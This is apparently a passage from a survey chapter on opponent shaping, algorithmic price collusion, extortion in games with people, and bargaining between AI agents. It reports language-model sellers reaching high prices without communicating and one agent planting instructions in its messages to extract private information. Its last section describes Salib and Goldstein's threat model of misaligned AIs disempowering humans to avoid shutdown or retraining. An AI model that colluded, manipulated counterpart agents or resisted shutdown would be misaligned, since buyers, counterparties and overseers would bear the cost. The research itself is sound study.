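Language models can reach high prices without the long training that Q-learners need. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices and varied how similar the sellers were.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one short-sighted | 10% |
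| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers helped buyers, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed.

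Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The models couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. The next table uses Lee's averages for the last 50 rounds, with the competitive equilibrium as the baseline. For scale, moving from competition to joint monopoly would raise the sellers' combined profit by 0.48 and lower buyers' surplus by 0.66.

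| Sellers | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' surplus | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | +0.38 | −0.52 | −0.14 |
| Four Gemini | +0.35 | −0.79 | −0.44 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | +0.44 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Four DeepSeek | +0.11 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Four GPT | −0.07 | −0.73 | −0.80 |
| One of each | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Buyers and sellers both lost in the GPT markets because prices usually drifted above the monopoly level. Sellers lost customers, and the remaining buyers paid more. Judged by profit alone, these markets would look competitive. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also got stuck at a price of 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

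When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini raised the price but DeepSeek profited more from it. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price. Gemini's price ended at an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's at 1.79. DeepSeek got 87 percent of the possible gain from moving from competition to monopoly, up from 24 percent in an all-DeepSeek market, while Gemini got 59 percent, down from 72 percent in an all-Gemini market. The follower benefits more, as in the price duopoly with a committed leader. Lee used small models and a single prompt, so other versions may well behave differently.

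How a firm sets up its language model can decide whether its profit comes from its rival or from buyers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested one set-up in which the model saw summaries of past results and revised its pricing every 25 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, the model took 71 to 72 percent of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting the algorithms' prices. Its advantage came at the expense of these slower learners rather than from higher prices.

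In another set-up, the model saw every past price and chose a new one each round. Its rival followed a simple rule, raising its price after a sale and lowering it after a round without one. From round 3 the model matched the rival's price, so the two split the sales and the rival kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21, stayed there and shared the profit about equally. This was a single run, but it shows how a seller can lead a predictable rival to high prices just by not undercutting it. In the same set-up, the model did much worse against a learner that used the model's prices to work out what every alternative price would have earned. That learner stayed slightly below the model's price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds.

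### Doubts about real markets

These experiments don't establish how common such prices are outside the laboratory. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that sellers use it widely. It also distinguishes high prices from collusion, in which several firms jointly keep prices up.

Other algorithms often compete. Bichler and colleagues paired standard learning algorithms as sellers of identical goods. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in five of the seven with it. But algorithms that learned only from what their own prices had earned typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach competitive prices, and buyers would pay more in the meantime.

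Field evidence suggests that the concern is real in at least some markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations which found that, in places with just two competitors, margins rose once both used pricing software but not when only one did. Werner (2025) found that prices in two-firm laboratory markets tended to rise, or at least not fall, as algorithms replaced human sellers.

### Shaping with more than two players

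Buyers can't respond strategically in these models, but in larger games those who lose may be players themselves. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extends SHAPER to games with three to five players, some of them shapers and the rest naive learners.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 for each other player who cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The table shows the payoffs for three players, assuming a player who cooperates alone gets zero.

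| Who cooperates | Each shaper | Each learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two learners, but not the one shaper | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| One learner, but not the two shapers | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A single shaper that gets two learners to cooperate while it defects makes everyone better off than if they all defected. If a second shaper replaces one of the learners and also defects, the total payoff falls and the remaining learner does worse than under mutual defection. Similarly, in the experiments, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when shapers became the majority because they exploited the remaining learners heavily.

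In the snowdrift game, one player has to clear a blocked road, and everyone benefits. Adding shapers raised the total payoff because they could more easily get a learner to clear the road. The shapers then benefited without doing any of the work.

Shaping was less reliable when a majority had to cooperate, as in the group stag hunt. In these games, two shapers among three players coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but shapers failed in larger groups. Souly and colleagues also found that a single shaper's advantage over ordinary learning shrank as the number of players grew. When shapers couldn't exploit the others, they sometimes accepted a lower payoff to avoid a bad outcome for everyone.

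### Companies and investors facing climate risk

Shaping could also help outsiders if the players' shared interest is to reduce a harm that affects everyone. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, studied this in InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought destroy part of the companies' capital. The probability of each kind of event in year $t$ is

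$$P_t = P_0 + \frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t},$$

where $U_t$ is what all companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\lambda$ is how effective that spending is, and $P_0$ and $\mu$ are constants.

A company pays for its own mitigation, but every company benefits. If $\lambda$ is very low, mitigation isn't worth its cost even to the group. If $\lambda$ is high enough, companies mitigate out of self-interest. Between these levels, mitigation is worth its cost to the group but not to the company that pays for it. With the simulation's original settings, Duque and colleagues found almost no such conflict, so they made mitigation 70 times as effective.

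They then trained all eight players with Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues used on language models. The companies shared one network and the investors another. These players ended with more total wealth and spent less on mitigation than players trained with PPO, including groups whose investors were rewarded for backing greener companies. They spent mainly when climate risk was rising and split the cost among the companies, whose wealth also stayed more equal.

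Training every player to maximise the group's total reward worked worse once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues attribute part of Advantage Alignment's success to a temporary estimation error. Each player's estimate of its future rewards lags behind its improving strategy, so its results keep exceeding that estimate, and the method responds by favouring cooperation early in training.

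The benefit to the public is less clear. The probability of at least one harmful event in the final year fell to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows, but it fell just as far with ordinary learners that spent more. The simulation measures only companies' capital and investors' cash, so the gain it shows goes to companies and investors.

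## Experiments in which programs shape people and people shape programs

The learners in most of the previous sections were programs, which respond only to their payoffs. People also care about how their payoff compares with the other player's and whether the other player is a person. Some give up money rather than accept an unequal outcome.

### People facing extortionate programs

*Extortion* (Milinski, 2021) reviews the first test of extortion on people, which Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Milinski published in 2014. Participants played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a program. Some programs used extortion, which keeps the shaper's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the learner's. Others used a generous strategy, which always cooperates after mutual cooperation and punishes defection only mildly.

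Every extortionate program earned more than the person it played. But the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with the extortionate programs only half as often as with the generous ones. People gave in to extortion for roughly the first half of the game, then held back before their cooperation rate reached 75 percent, even though they would have earned more by cooperating more.

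Milinski calls this costly punishment. The stronger of the two extortionate programs, which used a factor of 3, lost three points for each point that a person gave up. Since the program's strategy was fixed, people gained nothing by punishing it.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested whether extortion would do better if people had longer to learn and knew what they were playing. The researchers assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32 and used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortionate program again used a factor of 3.

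| Rounds | Did people know it was a program? | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26) | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 60 | Yes | No clear difference | No clear trend |
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |

Extortion did better only when people played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program. In that group, people cooperated in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. If people had refused to cooperate only because they learned slowly, cooperation should also have risen in the 500-round game where they didn't know they faced a program. It fell instead, which fits better with people refusing in order to punish extortion. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine.

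When people knew what they were playing against, they cooperated with the generous program in 65 percent of rounds over the long game and with the extortioner in 68 percent. Someone who always defects against the generous program averages 2.23, only 0.77 less than with full cooperation, while the program's average drops from 3 to 0.69. Extortion therefore won partly because many people took advantage of the generous program.

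Each program fixes the relation between its score and the other player's, so the programs' averages imply that people averaged about 1.65 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. The next table applies the accounting rule to the long game in which people knew they were playing a program. Its last row covers only the final 60 rounds, when the extortioner averaged 3.13.

| Baseline | Extortioner's gain | Person's change | Transferred | Created | Destroyed |
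|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (1, 1) | 1.94 | +0.65 | 0 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Generous program (2.26, 2.75) | 0.68 | −1.11 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Mutual cooperation (3, 3), final 60 rounds | 0.13 | −1.29 | 0.13 | 0 | 1.16 |

Even after people had learned to cooperate more, the extortioner barely beat mutual cooperation, and people lost about ten times what it gained.

### Language models facing the same programs

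In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with five small open language models. Three were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, with a strong and a mild version of each.

On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more often with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Against extortioners, their games mostly ended up close to mutual defection, where both players earn less than they would if the model always cooperated.

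At least some of these refusals had a different cause from the costly punishment seen in people, which they resemble. In its written reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B often compared only the payoffs for the coming round, which always favour defection. When the researchers added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate programs widened from 53 to 80 points. Qwen now kept cooperating with generous programs, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed. A player that maximised its total payoff would have given in to the extortioner, so the reminder seems to have made Qwen reciprocate more without making it plan well for the long term.

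The instruction-tuned models cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. An extortioner would do well against such a learner, although larger and newer models may behave differently.

### Replacing a partner or leaving

Punishing an extortioner becomes riskier if the extortioner can replace anyone who refuses to cooperate. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) studied this with people on both sides. One participant acted as an employer and played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two workers. In one version, a third worker waited without pay, and every ten rounds the employer could replace one of the two active workers with the one waiting.

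Milinski reports that almost half the employers who could replace workers became extortionate, compared with one participant among those who could not. The extortionate employers cooperated less than their workers but still rewarded them for cooperating. They earned more than the other employers, while their workers earned less than other workers. Employers were more likely to replace workers who cooperated half the time or less, so a worker who punished an employer risked at least ten rounds without pay.

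A bonus for winning had a similar effect. In another experiment that Milinski describes, two equally placed players tended to use generous strategies, but when the researchers publicly offered one of them extra money for outscoring the other, that player often turned to extortion. The partners' refusals didn't stop the extortion, and in all but one group the extortioners became less cooperative over time.

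The learner would be better protected if it could leave. Suppose a person can earn $w$ per round elsewhere, with $w$ between 1 and 3, and stays only if the game pays at least that much. If the person always cooperates and the shaper cooperates with probability $c$, the person averages $3c$ and the shaper $5 - 2c$. The shaper must set $c$ to at least $w/3$, so the most it can earn is

$$5 - \tfrac{2}{3}w.$$

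If the alternative pays 1, the shaper can get up to 4.33. If it pays 2, the limit is 3.67, and if it pays 3, the shaper can get no more than it would from mutual cooperation. People who also refuse unfair treatment would lower these limits further. The participants who faced extortionate programs had no such alternative. They could resist only by refusing to cooperate, which lowered their own payoffs.

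### A program trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built shapers that use information about how a particular person learns, which extortion does not need. They first trained a neural network on data from people playing a task, so that it could predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer the choices this network simulated. When the second program played real people, the network tracked each person's choices so that the program could adapt.

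In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It got people to choose its target square 70 percent of the time by placing that square's rewards in rounds when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards in rounds when people were unlikely to choose that one. People saw only the results of their own choices, so they had little chance of noticing the pattern.

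The program had to be trained for the learner it was steering. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated person to choose the target only 58 percent of the time, and one trained on people's choices got the algorithm to choose it only 55 percent of the time. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to audit reward schedules for this kind of covert steering.

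### The same method with two goals

The researchers also used the method in a trust task, in which the two sides can gain together. A person, the investor, gets 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how many to send to the program. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the program returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. If the investor sends $I$ units, the two players earn a total of $20 + 2I$ in that round. The repayment only divides this total, but it affects how much the investor sends next time.

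If the investor sends nothing, it ends with 200 units and the program with nothing. If it always sends everything and the program returns half, each ends with 300. The investor breaks even when the program returns a third of the tripled amount.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one program to maximise its own earnings and another to make both players' final earnings equal. The selfish program played 209 people and the equalising program played 155. The selfish program began with high repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little early on, it sometimes returned 75 percent to encourage them to send more. The equalising program also repaid generously at first, but later adjusted its repayments to how much people sent. People sent larger amounts to this program as the game went on.

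The selfish program earned significantly more than the equalising one, which left a significantly smaller gap between the players. For any given investment, the total is the same, so a program can earn more only by leaving the investor less. The selfish program's extra earnings were therefore a transfer, except to the extent that it led people to invest more.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, report that the selfish program earned 273 units from people. Under the task's rules, those people finished with more than their initial 200 units only if they sent, on average, more than 13.65 of their 20 units per round. The researchers also report that people and the equalising program both earned a lot, which they call a win-win.

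The equalising program's goal did not require it to raise the players' total earnings or leave the investor better off. If the players earn equal amounts in a round, each gets $10 + I$, so the investor does better than with no investment only if it sends more than 10 units. If the investor sent 5 units every round, the program could meet its goal perfectly by returning nothing. Both players would end with 150 units, 50 fewer than the investor would have had without investing.

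Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with language models as investors and trained new programs against each model. The selfish program earned 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing despite low repayments. The two players can earn at most 600 together, so GPT-3.5 ended with no more than 223. It lost money unless it sent more than 94 percent of its units.

Gemini-1.5 adjusted its investments more closely to what it got back. It earned 224, and the selfish program it played with earned 205. Compared with no investment, Gemini gained 24 and the program gained 205, so all of the program's gain was created surplus. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested little whatever the program did. This kept the selfish program from earning more than they did, but it also meant that both sides earned little with the equalising program. These are all older models, and newer ones may invest differently.

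### People leading programs in a duopoly

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) reversed the roles. People chose quantities for 40 rounds in the same duopoly that Stackelberg's leader and follower play, but with larger numbers. They knew that the other seller was a program but not which rule it used. Of the 681 first-time players, 50 played in a laboratory for money. The rest played online, where the only reward was a place on a public high-score list.

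Each program used one of five learning rules. The best-response program chose the most profitable quantity against the person's last choice, and fictitious play did the same against all the person's past choices. The trial-and-error program moved its quantity by four units at a time and reversed direction when its profit fell. The imitator copied whichever seller had earned more in the last round. The reinforcement learner favoured quantities that had earned it more in the past. Every program except the reinforcement learner, which was already random, had random variation added.

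In the Nash equilibrium, both sellers produce 36. A committed leader would produce 54 and its follower 27.

| Program's rule | Person, program (internet) | Person, program (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0, 27.8 | 48.7, 29.3 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1, 31.9 | 41.3, 33.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0, 32.1 | 38.5, 35.0 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5, 35.7 | 42.8, 37.6 |
| Imitation | 46.4, 48.4 | 40.3, 45.4 |

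People most clearly led the best-response program into the follower's role. It cut its output almost at once, while fictitious play did so gradually and required more patience. Fictitious play also kept more profit than any other program, settling above 1,000 per round, compared with 729 for a perfect follower. People could also exploit the trial-and-error program. The highest individual scores came from games against the reinforcement learner but depended on luck, because its random early choices sometimes left it producing very little.

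Against the best-response program, one person did better than a committed leader by repeating a cycle of four quantities: 108, 70, 54 and 42. When the person produces 108, the price falls to zero, so the person loses only the production cost of 1 per unit. The program responds by producing nothing in the next round, and the person sells 70 units at a high price. The program then returns to the market in two steps, and the person produces 108 again. The table gives average profits per round if the program makes no random changes, with the Nash equilibrium as the baseline.

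| Person's quantities | Person's profit | Program's profit | Transferred | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Always 54 | 1,458 | 729 | 162 | 405 |
| 108, 70, 54, 42, repeated | 1,520 | 421 | 224 | 651 |

The best possible cycle earns 1,522, so this player, who commented afterwards "tricked him", came within two points of it. A formula simulated the buyers in this market, so no real buyers benefited from the lower prices.

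Most people did less well. First-time players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs, so their aggressive play often gained them nothing. Those who played again averaged more than the equilibrium profit against the best-response and fictitious-play programs. Dürsch and colleagues compared these repeat players with a simulated player that was given the program's exact next quantity but did not account for its own influence on later rounds. The repeat players earned more than the simulated one against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. This is strong evidence that they were shaping the programs, because better predictions alone could not have earned them that much.

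The imitator was the only program that earned more than the people it played. If a person raises output from 36 to 54 while the imitator stays at 36, the person earns 972 and the imitator 648. The imitator then copies the person's output of 54, and both earn nothing. Because the imitator doesn't cut its output when a person produces more, a person can't push it into the follower's role. People earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs, and both sides' profits fell over time.

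People tried to lead programs much more than they try to lead one another. Their average output in this study was 33 percent above the Nash equilibrium quantity, whereas people in a similar experiment with human opponents produced 9 percent less than that quantity. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care more about being fair to other people than to programs, or may expect other people to retaliate or be harder to lead.

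Low stakes also explain some of the aggression. In the laboratory, first-time players whose pay depended on their profits produced 43.1 units on average, while those paid a fixed amount produced 48.2. Even the players paid according to profit produced well above the equilibrium quantity of 36.

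## Which games advanced AI agents and people play

Researchers chose the games in those experiments. In ordinary dealings, players aren't given a payoff matrix, and writers on advanced AI disagree about which one fits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with shared aims fail to work together, roughly as in the stag hunt. In conflict, agents' aims differ, roughly as in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense, roughly as sellers do when they raise prices together. The same system can be in several games at once. For example, a shopping agent shares an interest with its user while it haggles with a seller's agent over a fixed sum.

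### One purchase

Suppose a seller would accept 60 or more, and a buyer would pay up to 100. A sale creates a total payoff of 40, and the price determines how they divide it. Evenly matched agents might settle on 80. The table shows what can happen if the buyer gets a stronger agent.

| Without the stronger agent | With it | Buyer | Seller | Transferred | Created | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
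| Sale at 80 | Sale at 70 | +10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No sale | Sale at 70 | +30 | +10 | 0 | 30 | +40 |
| Sale at 80 | No sale | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

The last row need not be a blunder. Suppose the buyer's agent makes one final offer and knows only that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Its best offer is 50, which a seller with a minimum of 60 refuses. These are the averages over all possible sellers:

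| Buyer's agent | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 80 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Offers 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Finds out the seller's minimum and offers that | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When the buyer offers 50 instead of 80, the buyer gains 9 and the seller loses 19.5, so 9 of the seller's loss goes to the buyer and the other 10.5 is destroyed. A buying agent that can find out the seller's minimum price never loses a sale, but it leaves the seller no surplus. Half of the agent's gain over offering 50 is new surplus, and the other half comes from the seller.

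Some AI agents try to get private information from the agents they negotiate with. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. In one, an agent slipped instructions into its messages to get the other agent to reveal such information.

### Agents that trade for people

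Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of unequal agents trading real goods, though in a smaller market. In it, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on their own.

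The researchers ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead, and nobody knew about the difference. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

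The price differences are transfers. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents, which could have created new surplus. But both groups traded in the same markets, so the Opus agents may have taken some of those deals from the Haiku agents. The result therefore doesn't show that total gains from trade rose.

The people with weaker agents gave little sign of noticing their losses. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Unlike the people who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs, someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to refuse the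 next deal or look for a better agent.

The main problem between an agent and its user may be a lack of information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that better bargaining would not have fixed.

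Shared interest has limits too. 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This may have been good for the group, but it was worse for those users. According to the same report, Anthropic asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching fair outcomes. Users may also defer to an agent that has its own leanings. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) found that 86 percent of the time, professional analysts chose the option their agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

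People can also be the stronger side. In an earlier trial called Project Vend, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its office. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of drinks that sold online for $15, missing up to $85 in total gains. Anthropic employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Does the stronger model take more?

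Bargaining tests with invented goods give mixed evidence on whether larger models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) treated consumer sales as a zero-sum contest over the price and found that larger models did better. OpenAI's o3 was the best buyer and the best seller, and the price depended more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its results. In the simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often took the entire surplus as the seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the set-up favoured it.

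One possible explanation is that the most capable models tend toward an even split. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), neither side knew the other's limit. As a buyer, o3 got 44 to 50 percent of the surplus whether the item was cheap or expensive, which would mean a price of 80 to about 82 in the purchase above. Weaker models' shares varied more with the item's value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, also found that a more capable buyer didn't necessarily get more for its owner, because capability led to more balanced deals. The agents realised most of the possible gains but took a long time to agree.

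These results suggest that stronger agents have a moderate advantage that depends on the market and the role, rather than consistently outperforming weaker ones. The effect of an agent's behavior is less clear. "Warmer" agents did better in a competition described in MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. Tough agents had a slight edge in Project Swap, but the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

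### What changes the game

An outside option limits what a stronger agent can take. If the seller in the purchase example has another buyer offering 75, no agent can get it to accept less. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers facing a monopoly seller paid higher prices and reached fewer agreements. A bad impression of the seller also made deals less likely, especially when the buyer had no substitute.

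Patience matters for a similar reason, since a player that can wait has less need to take a poor offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave the seller a discount factor of 0.9 and the less patient buyer one of 0.4, and the buyer's share fell to 37 percent in the version with the higher retail price. Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, in which both sides know everything about each other, predicts a much larger drop, to at most 16 percent.

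Pushing for the best price can be unprofitable when the same buyer and seller deal repeatedly. Suppose the buyer gains 20 per sale at a price of 80. If its agent pushes the price down to 65, the buyer gains 35 once, but the seller then refuses to deal with it again. The lower price is more profitable only if the chance of each further sale at 80 is below 43 percent. The threat of refusal protects the seller only if the seller can tell that 65 was a bad price.

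The stronger side also has reason to demand less if the total surplus depends on the weaker side's effort. Suppose the seller can spend 12 on improvements that raise the item's value to the buyer by 30, and the two bargain afterwards.

| Buyer's share of the surplus | Does the seller improve the item? | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 35 | 23 |
| 70% | No | 28 | 12 |

A buyer whose agent always wins 70 percent does worse than one whose agent splits evenly, because the seller expects to get back only 9 of the 12 it would spend on improvements and so doesn't make them. The buyer does best if it can commit in advance to taking just under 60 percent. The seller's share is then barely enough to make the improvements worthwhile, and the buyer gets almost 42.

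An agent's ability to commit need not depend on its intelligence. If a buyer's agent can prove that its owner forbids it to pay more than 65, the seller must accept 65 or lose the sale, however capable the seller's agent is. But if the seller's agent can also prove that it may not accept less than 90, both sides lose the sale, as in chicken when neither player yields. Anthropic has considered having users sign documents that confirm an agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to 凤凰网. A price limit in such a document could serve as a visible commitment.

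A company whose agent handles thousands of sales can learn how customers' agents respond, while a customer who buys a sofa every ten years learns almost nothing. The company could then plan its offers around what customers come to expect. The trials above mostly compare bargaining strength within separate deals, so they are weak evidence about whether agents can shape one another over time.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets run by agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. An auction leaves less room for haggling, but its designer can still exploit bidders that learn predictably, as the schemes for selling to no-regret buyers show.

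### A prisoner's dilemma that law could change

Haggling assumes that both sides will still exist after the deal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have roughly human-level abilities, pursue goals people don't want, and are capable enough to threaten that assumption. Under current law such a system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. The system therefore has a reason to disempower humans before they stop it, and humans have a reason to act first. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

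| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, "attack" includes shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. Attacking is better for each side no matter what the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that punishing AIs for bad behaviour wouldn't help, since the AIs already expect the worst.

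Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make AIs work. If humans exploited AIs and the AIs obeyed, humans would now get 3,500 and AIs would get 1,500, and this outcome would be the new equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein call such rights roughly zero-sum because, compared with a successful human attack, the rights move 1,500 from humans to AIs. Compared with mutual attack, however, humans gain 2,500 and AIs gain 500, so the rights transfer nothing.

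Their stronger objection is that the arrangement is fragile. AIs must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs over leaving them alone. If a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both conditions. AIs would also know that humans could repeal the rights later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model each trade creates a surplus of 3 for each side, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. As evidence that trade reduces violence, they cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and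 Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

The payoffs also show that contracts don't make cooperation the best choice in every case. If the other side attacks, attacking still gives 1,000 and trading gives nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and each side needs some confidence in the other. If trade will eventually be worth $V$ to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above

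$$\frac{1000}{V-4000}.$$

When $V$ is barely above 5,000, this is almost 100 percent. It falls to 50 percent at 6,000 and to 17 percent at 10,000.

Impatience is a bigger problem. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 only to a player that values each trade at more than 99.94 percent of the one before. For a less patient player, no number of trades is enough unless each trade is worth more. The argument also requires that neither side can foresee a last trade.

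Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AIs of moderate power. They consider today's systems too weak for this kind of contest, and they accept that a far stronger system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. They argue that humans could have something to sell for a long time, even to AIs that are better than them at every task, because an AI may do best by spending its time where its advantage is largest and buying the rest.

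They also acknowledge that a different game might fit. If a lone attacker got 2,500 instead of 5,000, the original matrix would already be a stag hunt, and reassurance might keep the peace without new rights. If mutual attack gave each side −1,000 instead of 1,000, the game would be chicken, and each side would want to be the first to commit to attacking.
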